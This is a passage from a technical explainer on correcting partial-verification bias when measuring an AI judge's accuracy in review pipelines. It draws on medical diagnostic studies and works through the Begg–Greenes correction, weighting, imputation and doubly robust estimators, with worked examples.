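If crowd workers instead read every answer, and either they or the judge could escalate it, a fault would stay hidden only when both missed it. If the judge missed 20% of faults and the crowd independently missed 10%, only 2% would escape. But the crowd would have to read all 10,000 answers instead of 875, and the two might well tend to miss the same faults, in which case more than 2% would escape.

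### When a lower tier's label counts as the truth

Substituting crowd labels for missing expert verdicts creates differential verification, which changes the judge's figures. In the three-tier example, the 40 faults that the crowd dropped are recorded as sound, so 40 of the judge's correct flags count as false alarms. The judge's measured precision is then 360/875, or 41.1%, instead of 45.7%. Precision was the most reliable figure when experts reviewed every flagged answer, but it becomes biased when crowd labels count as the truth.

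In the confidence example, the crowd settled 40 items wrongly, which could lower or raise the judge's measured accuracy on the 1,000 escalated items. That accuracy falls from 60% to 56% if the crowd contradicted a correct verdict each time, and rises to 64% if it endorsed a wrong verdict each time.

A medical study shows how much difference a second reference standard can make. In *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*, Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues asked whether patients who could fully straighten an injured elbow could safely skip an X-ray. They examined 1,740 adults and children at five emergency departments in England. Of the 1,138 who could not straighten the elbow, 521 had a fracture.

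Adults who could straighten the elbow were meant to go home without an X-ray, while doctors could decide whether to X-ray a child. Anyone not X-rayed got a telephone call seven to ten days later. Those who still had pain or trouble using the arm came back for an X-ray, and the investigators assumed the rest had no significant fracture. They found 17 fractures among the 598 patients with a negative test whom they could follow up. Pooling the X-rays and the telephone calls gave a sensitivity of 96.8% and a negative predictive value of 97.2%.

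But 181 of those 598 patients did have an X-ray at their first visit. The published counts allow a comparison of the two methods.

| Patients who could straighten the elbow | Number | Fractures found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults, X-ray at first visit** | 58 | 2 | 3.4% |
| **Adults, telephone call** | 253 | 3 | 1.2% |
| **Children, X-ray at first visit** | 123 | 12 | 9.8% |
| **Children, telephone call** | 164 | 0 | 0% |
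| **All, X-ray at first visit** | 181 | 14 | 7.7% |
| **All, telephone call** | 417 | 3 | 0.7% |

De Groot and colleagues reworked the study assuming that the 181 were a random sample of the patients who tested negative. The counts then imply a sensitivity of about 92% and a negative predictive value of 92.3%, below the 97% or more that de Groot and colleagues describe as desirable.

That assumption is doubtful for the children, because doctors presumably X-rayed the ones they were worried about, who were more likely to have a fracture. It is more plausible for the adults, because 52 of the 58 were X-rayed when staff, mostly temporary, misunderstood the protocol or did not know about it. The adults also had more fractures in the X-ray group, but with two cases against three, the difference could easily be chance.

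The telephone call may also have missed small fractures that were healing without trouble. None of the 12 fractures in children needed an operation. The pooled figures are probably too favourable if a fracture means any break that an X-ray would show, but they may be close to right if it means an injury that needs treatment. The lung-scan study had the same problem of definition with small clots. De Groot and colleagues advise researchers to report accuracy separately for each reference standard. *Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) uses the elbow data to illustrate a statistical model that does this. The model treats X-ray and follow-up as different kinds of evidence about an unobserved true state and estimates the test's accuracy against each.

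Crowd workers and experts can differ in the same way. Crowd workers may call an answer faulty because it reads badly, while experts may do so only if it is wrong. A pipeline team can follow the same advice by reporting the judge's agreement with the crowd on the 800 items separately from its agreement with the experts on the 200.

If a team assumes the judge was right on the 9,000 items that nobody reviewed, it is using the judge as its own reference standard. Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for faults in shunts, which drain fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. According to the article, this kind of overlap inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

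### Reviewers who see the earlier verdict

Incorporation can also happen through a reviewer's judgment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term diagnostic review bias for cases in which people reading the reference test already know the result of the test under study and may search harder for disease after a positive result.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge answers from an AI system they know is usually right. In one, 192 participants answered four difficult two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a probability for each option before and after talking to a language model, which answered three of the four correctly.

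The average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their odds on its answer increased by a factor of about 4.5 when the model was right and roughly doubled when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both options did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

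The other experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to read the model's answers to 48 questions and research each one online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong, even among those offered $15 for each correct answer. Their accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as the 73% reached by ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer.

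Participants in both experiments mostly worked outside their own fields, and the models are now several generations old. But a model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who worked alone agreed with a language model's labels 43.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for those who saw its suggestions. The model's measured precision and recall also rose.

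Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers, who tagged the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model scored significantly higher when their labels served as the truth. The score therefore depends on whether the reviewers had seen the model's answers. The increase does not prove that the suggestions made the labels worse, because such tags often have no single right answer.

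In a cascade, this kind of deference raises the judge's measured accuracy but makes the final output worse. Suppose the crowd workers in the confidence example see the judge's verdicts, accept half of the 320 wrong verdicts, and make no other mistakes. The judge's measured accuracy on the escalated items rises from 60% to 76%, and the number of errors in the final output rises from 310 to 430.

Deference to the judge can also bias a spot check of passed items. In the running example, a random sample of 365 passed answers contains four misses on average, which gives an estimate of 100 misses among all 9,125. If the expert sees that the judge passed these answers and overlooks two of the four misses, the estimate falls to 50, and the judge's estimated sensitivity rises from 80% to 88.9%.

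Hiding the judge's verdict does not work when only flagged items reach the expert, because anyone who knows how the queue works knows that the judge called every item in it faulty. Recchia and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators who can guess what a model would say may be biased before the review starts. Mixing a random selection of passed items into the queue hides the verdict and also provides the sample needed to count misses. The problem is smaller with uncertain or disputed items, because an item's presence in the queue does not reveal which way the judge leaned.

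### Where the escalation threshold comes from

A confidence-based rule escalates verdicts below a cut-off. If a team tunes the cut-off using labels from escalated items, it has evidence only about verdicts below the current cut-off. The team may find that the verdicts just below it are nearly all right, which would justify escalating less. But the labels give only a hint about the verdicts just above it, and almost no information about the most confident errors, which are furthest from the cut-off.

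*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets its escalation cut-offs using a random sample of human-labelled items, about 500 in most of its experiments. The AI judges chose the better of two texts, and the human majority choice counted as correct. The user sets a limit on how often the verdicts the pipeline keeps may disagree with people, and the acceptable risk of exceeding that limit.

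The procedure starts with a strict cut-off, such as a confidence of 0.999. It counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on items that meet the cut-off, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the cut-off step by step as long as the upper limit stays within the tolerance. In a cascade, each judge has its own cut-off, and items below it go to a more expensive judge. If an item meets no judge's cut-off, the pipeline gives no verdict.

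In the confidence example, a random set of 500 items would contain about 450 confident verdicts, and at the true error rate of 3%, 13 or 14 of those would be wrong. With 13 errors, the team could say with 90% confidence that no more than about 4.2% of the confident verdicts are wrong. Labels for all 1,000 escalated items would not give any upper limit on the error rate among confident verdicts.

Jung and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones over 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled and new items. They allowed a 10% risk of failure, so the method should meet its target in at least 90% of runs.

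| How the cut-off was set | Runs that met a 90% agreement target on summaries | Runs that met an 85% agreement target on chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own confidence, taken at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Labelled set, GPT-4 only, no margin for chance | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Labelled set with an upper limit, cascade of three judges | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The middle row shows why a random labelled set is not enough. A cut-off that just meets the target on 500 items does so partly by luck, and it misses the target on new items about half the time. Rao and Callison-Burch saw the same optimism in their simulated pipelines. On a set of graded assistant replies, a pipeline that started with Jev beat the best single judge by 0.6 points when they chose the cut-off on the same items they used for scoring. When they chose it on half of the items and scored the other half, the pipeline was 0.9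 points below the best single judge.

To meet its guarantee, Jung and colleagues' cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the summaries and 63.2% of the chatbot answers in these tests, and left the rest for people. The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones, although the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs when the labelled and new answers came from different AI models.

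The items the judges declined to decide tended to be hard for people too. On the chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the items the judges decided. A rule that escalates low-confidence items therefore sends experts the cases where human verdicts are least reliable as a gold standard. Labels for a random sample of confident verdicts would be more reliable on average and would also reveal errors that the rule hides.

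## The Begg–Greenes correction

In the running example, pooling the expert reviews of flagged and passed answers gave a sensitivity of 99.0% instead of the true 80%. Begg and Greenes's correction gets the correct 80% from the same reviews. It works because the reviews give a fair estimate of each group's fault rate and the team knows how many items each group contains.

### Deriving the estimator

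Sensitivity is the probability that the check flags an item, given that the item is faulty. Bayes' rule, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability, rewrites it using the probability that an item is faulty, given the check's result:

**Sensitivity = P(faulty | flagged)·P(flagged) / [P(faulty | flagged)·P(flagged) + P(faulty | passed)·P(passed)]**

The numerator is the share of all items that are both flagged and faulty. The denominator adds the share that are faulty but passed, so it equals the prevalence.

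The check processes every item, so the team can count P(flagged) and P(passed) exactly. The other two terms are fault rates for whole groups, and experts have seen only part of each group. The correction therefore assumes that the reviewed items in each group have the same fault rate as the whole group. Statisticians call this condition missing at random. The decision to review an item may depend on recorded facts, here the check's result, but among items with the same recorded facts it must not depend on the unknown true status.

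Under that assumption, the fault rate among reviewed items can stand in for the rate in the whole group. Suppose a group has N items, and experts review n of them and find x faulty. The estimated number of faults in the group is then N·x/n. Call this estimate F1 for the N1 flagged items and F0 for the N0 passed items. The estimates rebuild the full two-by-two table, which gives:

**Sensitivity = F1 / (F1 + F0)**

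**Specificity = (N0 − F0) / [(N0 − F0) + (N1 − F1)]**

In the running example, experts reviewed every flagged answer, so F1 is the 400 faults they found. They also found four faults among the 365 passed answers they read, a rate of 1.1%. Applying that rate to all 9,125 passed answers gives F0 = 9,125 × 4/365 = 100. Sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%, and specificity is 9,025/9,500, or 95%.

The correction reverses the odds formula for the bias. The reviewed answers contain 400 catches and four misses, or odds of 100 to 1. The experts reviewed flagged answers at 25 times the rate of passed ones, so dividing by 25 gives corrected odds of 4 to 1, or a sensitivity of 80%. If they had reviewed no passed answers, the passed group would have no measured fault rate and the correction would be impossible.

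### The stress-echocardiography study

The correction makes a much larger difference in the study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, in which only 78 of 487 patients had the definitive examination of their coronary arteries. Alonzo gives the counts.

| Stress echocardiography | Diseased | Healthy | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 43 | 7 | 30 | 80 |
| **Negative** | 15 | 13 | 379 | 407 |

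The verified patients alone give a sensitivity of 43/58, or 74.1%, and a specificity of 13/20, or 65.0%. The correction applies the disease rate among verified patients in each row to all patients in that row.

| Stress echocardiography | Disease rate among verified | Estimated diseased | Estimated healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 43/50 = 86.0% | 80 × 0.860 = 68.8 | 11.2 |
| **Negative** | 15/28 = 53.6% | 407 × 0.536 = 218.0 | 189.0 |

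The correction lowers estimated sensitivity from about three-quarters to 24.0% (68.8/286.8). Corrected specificity is 94.4% (189.0/200.2).

Almost all of this change comes from the 28 verified patients with a negative result, who represent all 407. If doctors chose those 28 because of other worrying signs, their disease rate of 53.6% is too high for the rest, and the corrected sensitivity is too low.

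### When recorded facts also influence review

The correction can also account for other factors that affect whether an item gets reviewed, if the team has recorded them. It then treats each combination of the check's result and those factors as a separate group.

Suppose users complained about 125 of the 9,125 passed answers, and the experts review those at a higher rate. They read 100 of the 125 and find 20 faulty. They read 240 of the other 9,000 and find two faulty.

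| Passed answers | Total | Reviewed | Faulty | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With a complaint** | 125 | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| **Without a complaint** | 9,000 | 240 | 2 | 75 |

The estimate is again 100 misses and a sensitivity of 80%. A team that did not record the complaints would have to treat the 340 reviewed answers as one group with 22 faults, and would estimate about 590 misses and a sensitivity of 40%.

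This method becomes impractical with many recorded facts. Ten yes-or-no facts and the check's result make 2,048 groups, most of which would contain no reviewed items. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Alonzo and Pepe that uses logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst fits the model to the reviewed items, then uses it to estimate the probability that each item, reviewed or not, is faulty. Estimated sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities over the flagged items, divided by their sum over all items. Unlike the grouped version, this also works with continuous facts, such as the length of an answer, but it depends on the model describing the data reasonably well.

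### Tiers and confidence bands as groups

The same calculation works for any number of groups, so it can cover a whole cascade. In the earlier three-tier example, experts read the 455 answers whose flags the crowd upheld. Suppose they also read the usual 365 answers that the judge passed and a random quarter of the 420 that the crowd dropped.

| Group | Answers | Read by experts | Faults found | Estimated faults |
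|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upheld by the crowd** | 455 | 455 | 360 | 360 |
| **Dropped by the crowd** | 420 | 105 | 10 | 40 |
| **Passed by the judge** | 9,125 | 365 | 4 | 100 |

The estimates in the last column match the true sensitivities of the judge (80%), the crowd (90%) and the whole cascade (72%), but they require 470 extra expert reviews.

Confidence bands can serve as groups in the same way. In the earlier example of a judge that escalates its unsure verdicts, suppose experts check a random 300 of the 9,000 confident verdicts and find nine wrong. They also check a random 80 of the 800 items that the crowd settled and find the judge wrong on 32. They had already reviewed the other 200 items, and the judge was wrong on 80 of those. The estimated errors are 270, 320 and 80, or 670 in 10,000 items, which gives the judge's true accuracy of 93.3%. To estimate sensitivity as well, the team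 would have to split each band by the judge's verdict.

The correction does not require accurate confidence scores. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a model's stated confidence only to sort its answers into bands, then sample at random within each band and weight the results by band size. They tested the method on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, of which GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% correctly. They repeatedly drew samples of its answers, pretended that only those had been checked, and compared the estimates with the known accuracy.

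With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when larger bands got proportionally more. Most answers fell into a few bands, so equal numbers put too many checks in bands that hardly affected the total. Proportional sampling did almost as well as the best possible allocation (2.41 points). This result applies to overall accuracy. A team measuring sensitivity has to find rare misses and may need to allocate its checks differently.

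### What a pipeline has to record

The correction requires information about items that no expert reviews, so a log that begins when an item enters the expert queue is not enough. The table lists the minimum information required.

| Record | Why the correction needs it |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict and score for every item, including those never reviewed | To count the items in each group |
| The judge's version and the thresholds in force | Items handled under different rules belong in different groups |
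| Each tier's label in its own field | A crowd label must not overwrite or replace an expert's verdict |
| Why each item was reviewed: flag, low confidence, dispute, complaint or random draw | To separate random samples from items that looked suspicious |
| The probability of review that the rule gave each item | To weight the reviewed items |
| Items selected for review but not reviewed, and the reason | Skipped items may differ from reviewed ones |
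| Any other information that influenced the choice | To form groups or fit a model |

For medical studies, de Groot and colleagues similarly advise researchers to collect as much detail as possible on anything that might influence who gets the reference test. They also recommend reporting how many patients were not verified and comparing their recorded characteristics with those of verified patients. A large difference would warn readers that there may be a lot of bias to correct.

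### Inverse probability weighting

A team can use inverse probability weighting instead of estimating a fault rate for each group. This method counts each reviewed item as 1/π items, where π is its probability of being reviewed. In the running example, each flagged answer counts once. Each passed answer that was reviewed counts 25 times because it had a 4% chance of review, so the four misses count as 100.

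When there are only a few simple groups, weighting and the Begg–Greenes correction are the same calculation. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, compared them in simulations and on two sets of patient records, and the estimates were identical to three decimal places every time.

Weighting is the natural choice when a pipeline's designers set the review rates, because they know each item's probability of review and do not need a model of which items are faulty. The probabilities can differ from item to item. If one passed answer has a 2% chance of review and another has a 20% chance, a fault found in the first counts as 50 faults and a fault found in the second counts as five.

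When review rates are not known, the analyst has to estimate them, and Alonzo reports that a wrong model of who gets verified biases the results. Very low rates can make the weighted estimate vary widely even when they are known exactly, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out. If experts review one in 1,000 of the judge's most confident passes, finding a single miss adds 1,000 to the estimated number of misses.

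### Multiple imputation

Imputation fills in the missing verdicts. The Begg–Greenes correction can be seen as a simple form of it, in which every unreviewed passed answer in the running example counts as 0.011 of a faulty answer. Multiple imputation instead randomly labels each unreviewed item faulty or sound, using its estimated probability of being faulty. It repeats this many times to produce a set of completed datasets. The analyst calculates sensitivity in each and averages the results.

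In the running example, a single round would mark roughly 96 of the 8,760 unreviewed passed answers as faulty. A proper procedure also varies the 1.1% rate between rounds, because it comes from only 365 reviews. The spread of results across rounds shows how much uncertainty the missing verdicts add.

The method's main attraction is convenience. Once the table is complete, the analyst can calculate any measure with ordinary software, including the F1 score or the area under the ROC curve. De Groot and colleagues also value the method because it can use many pieces of recorded information, and they compare it to a doctor who considers everything known about a patient before deciding whether to order a test.

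### The dispute over imputation

For a few years, the literature suggested that multiple imputation was both convenient and far more accurate than the Begg–Greenes correction. *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias* (Harel and Zhou, 2005), a working paper published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2006, applied both methods to a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Doctors had examined 900 patients but taken biopsies from only 88.

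| Diaphanography | Cancer | No cancer | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 26 | 11 | 30 | 67 |
| **Negative** | 7 | 44 | 782 | 833 |

The Begg–Greenes correction gave a sensitivity of 28%, while five versions of multiple imputation gave 71% to 72%. Harel and Zhou called the Begg–Greenes estimate "really bad in this scenario" and recommended imputation.

Both methods start from the same disease rates, so such a large difference should have looked suspicious. Alonzo notes that Hanley and colleagues questioned the claim in 2007. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, then showed that the two methods give similar results and that a computational error had caused the difference.

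Harel and Zhou (2008), in *Correction*, explained that their code had summed columns instead of rows, and so had reported predictive values as sensitivity and specificity. The published counts confirm this. They give a positive predictive value of 26/37 (70.3%) and a negative predictive value of 44/51 (86.3%), which is close to the 86% to 87% originally reported as specificity. In the corrected table, sensitivity is 29% to 30% with imputation and 29.2% with the Begg–Greenes correction.

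The *Correction* appeared in print before the paper by de Groot and colleagues and did not cite it. The journal's editors apologised for this in a notice attached to *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited (5880–5889)*.

The working paper's other example, a liver scan, probably has the same error, although the *Correction* mentions only the breast data. Harel and Zhou's imputed sensitivity and specificity, about 87% and 67%, are close to the scan's predictive values of 87.8% and 66.7%. Arifin and Yusof applied imputation to the same patients and got a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 73.8%, nearly identical to the Begg–Greenes figures of 83.6% and 73.8%.

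Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions still held because they rested on simulations, which the error had not affected. The simulations support a claim narrower than their original one. With 50 patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, the Begg–Greenes estimates averaged 90.6%, closer to the truth than any version of imputation. But the Begg–Greenes 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of runs, contained it in only 56%, compared with 94% for the version of imputation Harel and Zhou preferred. Imputation also gave the better average estimate in a simulation of a rare disease and a test with 30% sensitivity.

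Arifin and Yusof later found the opposite in simulations of a fairly rare disease. With 200 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, the Begg–Greenes estimate averaged 83.7% and imputation 80.0%. With 1,000 patients, they averaged 90.0% and 88.9%. Neither method is reliably better when there are few cases, and the difference between them shrinks as the number of cases grows.

It is more useful to distinguish cases by how much the analyst knows about why some patients were verified. De Groot's group tested this in *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011), using 1,292 patients from a study of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. They deleted reference results according to various rules and compared the corrected figures with those from the full data. Both the Begg–Greenes correction and multiple imputation worked well when the rule was known. When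 it was complex or unknown, the group recommended multiple imputation, which can use many recorded facts without the analyst having to specify the rule. It still cannot allow for unrecorded influences on who was verified.

### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting needs the right probabilities of review, and imputation needs a good model of which items are faulty. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. It starts with a predicted probability of being faulty, m, for every item. For reviewed items, it then adds the prediction error, weighted by the inverse of the review probability:

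**Estimated status = m + (actual status − m)/π if reviewed, and m if not**

The actual status is 1 for a faulty item and 0 for a sound one. Adding up the estimates over the flagged items gives F1, and adding them up over the passed items gives F0.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 0.5% of the passed answers in the running example are faulty. That is 45.6 faults among the 9,125 passed answers. Among the 365 reviewed answers, the model predicts 1.825 faults but the experts find four, a shortfall of 2.175. Multiplying the shortfall by 25 (9,125/365) gives 54.4, and adding this to the 45.6 predicted faults gives an estimated total of 100.

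Now suppose the model correctly predicts 1.1%, but the team thinks it reviewed 2% of the passed answers when it actually reviewed 4%. The predictions add up to 100. The model predicts four faults among the reviewed answers and the experts find four, so the wrong weight multiplies an error of zero and the total is still 100.

Alonzo reports that Alonzo and Pepe recommended doubly robust estimators for practical use after showing that weighting and imputation each fail when their own model is wrong. In a pipeline that selects items for review at random and at rates it sets itself, the weighting model is correct by design. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about combining human ratings with a language model's, where the probability of a human rating is known. A language model that judges poorly then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, while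 one that judges well makes it more precise because small prediction errors remain small after weighting.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends random human audits as the default way to evaluate AI agents when there is money for human reviewers. To use its estimator, the team must fix the audit rule in advance and give every run some chance of an audit. The team must also predict each run's result with a model that was not trained on that run, because training on the run's human label would make the model's errors look too small.

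The guarantee is weaker when the human ratings come from a non-random sample. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the weights from data in this case. The final estimate can then be wrong if both the weights and the predicted ratings are wrong.

### Comparing the methods on the heart-scan data

Arifin and Yusof's tutorial applies several of these methods to the SPECT heart scans of 2,688 patients, 471 of whom had angiography.

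| SPECT scan | Diseased | Healthy | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| **Negative** | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

The Begg–Greenes correction estimates 1,423 × 195/427 = 649.9 diseased patients with a positive scan and 1,265 × 5/44 = 143.8 with a negative one. Sensitivity is 649.9/793.6, or 81.9%. Weighting verified patients by the inverse of the observed verification rates gives the same figure.

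| Method | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified patients only, no correction** | 97.5% (95.3–99.7) | 14.4% |
| **Begg–Greenes** | 81.9% (68.1–93.1) | 59.2% |
| **Begg–Greenes, allowing for age** | 84.0% (69.7–93.6) | 59.1% |
| **Multiple imputation** | 80.3% (66.9–93.7) | 58.7% |
| **Multiple imputation, allowing for age** | 81.8% (69.8–93.7) | 58.6% |
| **Model in which verification can depend on true disease status** | 71.2% (62.2–80.1) | 64.4% |

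The uncorrected sensitivity has by far the narrowest interval and is probably the furthest from the truth. The four methods that assume data are missing at random agree to within four percentage points. Their intervals are much wider than that, mainly because only five verified patients had disease after a negative scan. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, found similar agreement, with sensitivity falling from 97% to 86% with the Begg–Greenes correction and to 87% with multiple imputation.

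The last row uses a model by Kosinski and Barnhart that drops the missing-at-random assumption. It lets the chance of angiography depend on whether the patient has the disease, as it might if doctors noticed signs they didn't record. Sensitivity is about 11 points lower than with the Begg–Greenes correction, and the positive predictive value rises to 65.5%, whereas the other methods leave it almost unchanged at around 45%. The choice of assumption therefore affects these results more than the choice between methods that share an assumption. De Groot and colleagues point out that the data are not enough to determine which assumption is right, because that would require the missing angiography results.

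## When the correction fails

The Begg–Greenes correction is only as accurate as the fault rate that experts measure among passed items. If they reviewed no passed items, there is no rate to apply. If they found only one or two misses, the measured rate is mostly chance. If they chose items because of warning signs that nobody recorded, the rate is wrong for the items they left out, and collecting more data the same way will not correct it.

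### When nobody reviews the passed items

Suppose the experts in the running example review all 875 flagged answers and nothing else. They find 400 faults. The 9,125 passed answers contain an unknown number of misses, u, which could be anything from zero to 9,125:

**Sensitivity = 400 / (400 + u)**

Sensitivity therefore lies between 4.2% (400/9,525) and 100%, and specificity lies between 0% and 95.1%. Every value of u fits the team's records equally well, so no statistical method can determine the true value from them. A pipeline with 100 times as many answers and the same rates would have the same ranges.

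Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible sensitivities. If the judge is no worse than guessing, passed answers are faulty no more often than flagged ones, so sensitivity is at least the share of answers the judge flags. Here that share is 8.75%, which hardly helps. Knowing the overall fault rate helps much more. If 4% to 6% of answers are faulty, there are 400 to 600 faults in total and sensitivity is at least 67%. But a team that reviewed only flagged answers would have to check some passed ones to learn that rate.

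More automated judging does not replace the missing expert verdicts either. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Any method that estimates calibration without true labels can be off by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many answers it processes, if accuracy can depart quickly enough from stated confidence. The proof describes a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one that produce identical outputs, so a method that relies only on outputs must give the same estimate for both. This is a worst case, and a second judge may well find real misses, but a team needs expert verdicts to know how many that judge overlooks.

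Often the gap covers only part of the passed group. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which true outcomes are observed. A court that refuses bail, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that the usual corrections assume every case had some chance of a label. That assumption is often false. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

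The same thing happens in the running example if experts review only the more doubtful passed answers. Suppose they read 300 of the 1,500 answers with the judge's "low" score and find 15 faults, but read none of the 7,625 with the "lowest" score. The "low" group has about 75 misses, but the "lowest" group could have anywhere from 0 to 7,625, so sensitivity lies between 4.9% and 84.2%. If the team ignored the scores and applied the 5% fault rate to all 9,125 passed answers, it would estimate 456 misses and a sensitivity of 47%, when the true sensitivity is 80%.

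De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps with the experts' own consistent decisions. They used records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers knew whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a worker investigated the report. Where the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5%, they recorded the outcome as negative. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated calls looked acceptable when tested on those calls. Its poor performance appeared only when they added the filled-in cases to the test.

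This approach assumes that people who consistently agree are usually right. In the running example, the equivalent is to count all 7,625 lowest-scoring answers as sound, which gives a sensitivity of 84.2%, the top of the possible range. The assumption may be reasonable for experienced call workers, but it is much harder to defend for an automated judge, because the team wants to test the judge's confident passes.

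Having experts review a small random sample of the whole passed group is more useful than any of these assumptions. If they read 365 randomly chosen passed answers and find four faults, an exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 61% to 94%. Without the sample, sensitivity could be anywhere from 4.2% to 100%.

### When the reviews find few misses

That interval is still wide because it depends on four faults, each counted as 25. In Cronin and Vickers's example of 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity of 57% depended on five of the 40 patients biopsied after a normal image having the disease. Sensitivity would have been 77% with two such patients, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Five in 40 is 12.5%, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from 4% to 27%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to about 80%.

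Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, with a test whose true area under the ROC curve was 0.750. People with higher test results were more likely to have the gold-standard examination, and nothing else affected who had it, so the data met the correction's assumption. They applied the correction to 2,000 simulated studies for each of several verification patterns. They calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the study's own data to see how much the estimate varies.

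| Who had the gold-standard examination | Middle 95% of corrected areas | 95% intervals that contained 0.750 |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone (no correction needed)** | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| **10%, mostly people with high results** | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| **30%, mostly people with high results** | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| **60%, mostly people with high results** | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| **10%, spread fairly evenly** | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
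| **60%, almost none from the lowest 40% of results** | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average, but the estimate from a single study could be far off. Cronin and Vickers compare the precision in the second row to that of a fully verified study of 100 patients. The last two rows show that the total number of examinations matters less than who gets them. Examining 500 people spread fairly evenly over the test results gave better estimates than examining 3,000 people and leaving out nearly everyone with a low result.

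The bootstrap intervals were too narrow because bootstrapping can only reuse the misses already in the data. If a study found none, every sample drawn from it will also have none, so its sensitivity will be 100%. Begg and Greenes's formula for intervals has a similar problem because its approximations need a reasonable number of misses.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published studies. One tested women for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, using swabs they took themselves. Of 435 participants, 122 had colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no confidence interval. No woman with a negative swab was found to be ill, but if one had been, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

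A study of PSA screening reported an area under the curve of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers estimate that one cancer among the roughly 2,300 men with very low PSA would have reduced it to 0.78. Results from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, in which doctors biopsied men regardless of PSA, suggest that a group like this one would contain well over 100 cancers.

Corrected sensitivity was more stable in a large study of SPECT heart scans. The study had 32 misses, and its corrected sensitivity of 65% would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40. Only 97 of the 6,745 patients with a negative scan had angiography, so a stable figure took few checks. But about a third of those 97 had heart disease, and if doctors had chosen them because they looked ill, the corrected sensitivity could be wrong despite being stable.

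When a random sample of passed items contains no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate. If a share p of the passed items is faulty, the chance that n of them, chosen at random, contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n reviews without a fault, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than 3/n.

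In the running example, finding no faults in 365 reviews gives an upper limit of 0.82% on the fault rate among passed answers. At that rate, about 75 of the 9,125 passed answers would be misses and sensitivity would be 400/475, or 84%, although the correction gives 100%. The true sensitivity, 80%, is below even 84% because a sample with no faults would occur only about 2% of the time. The table gives the limits for other results.

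| Faults found in 365 random passed answers | Estimated misses | Corrected sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 100% | 84%–100% (one-sided) |
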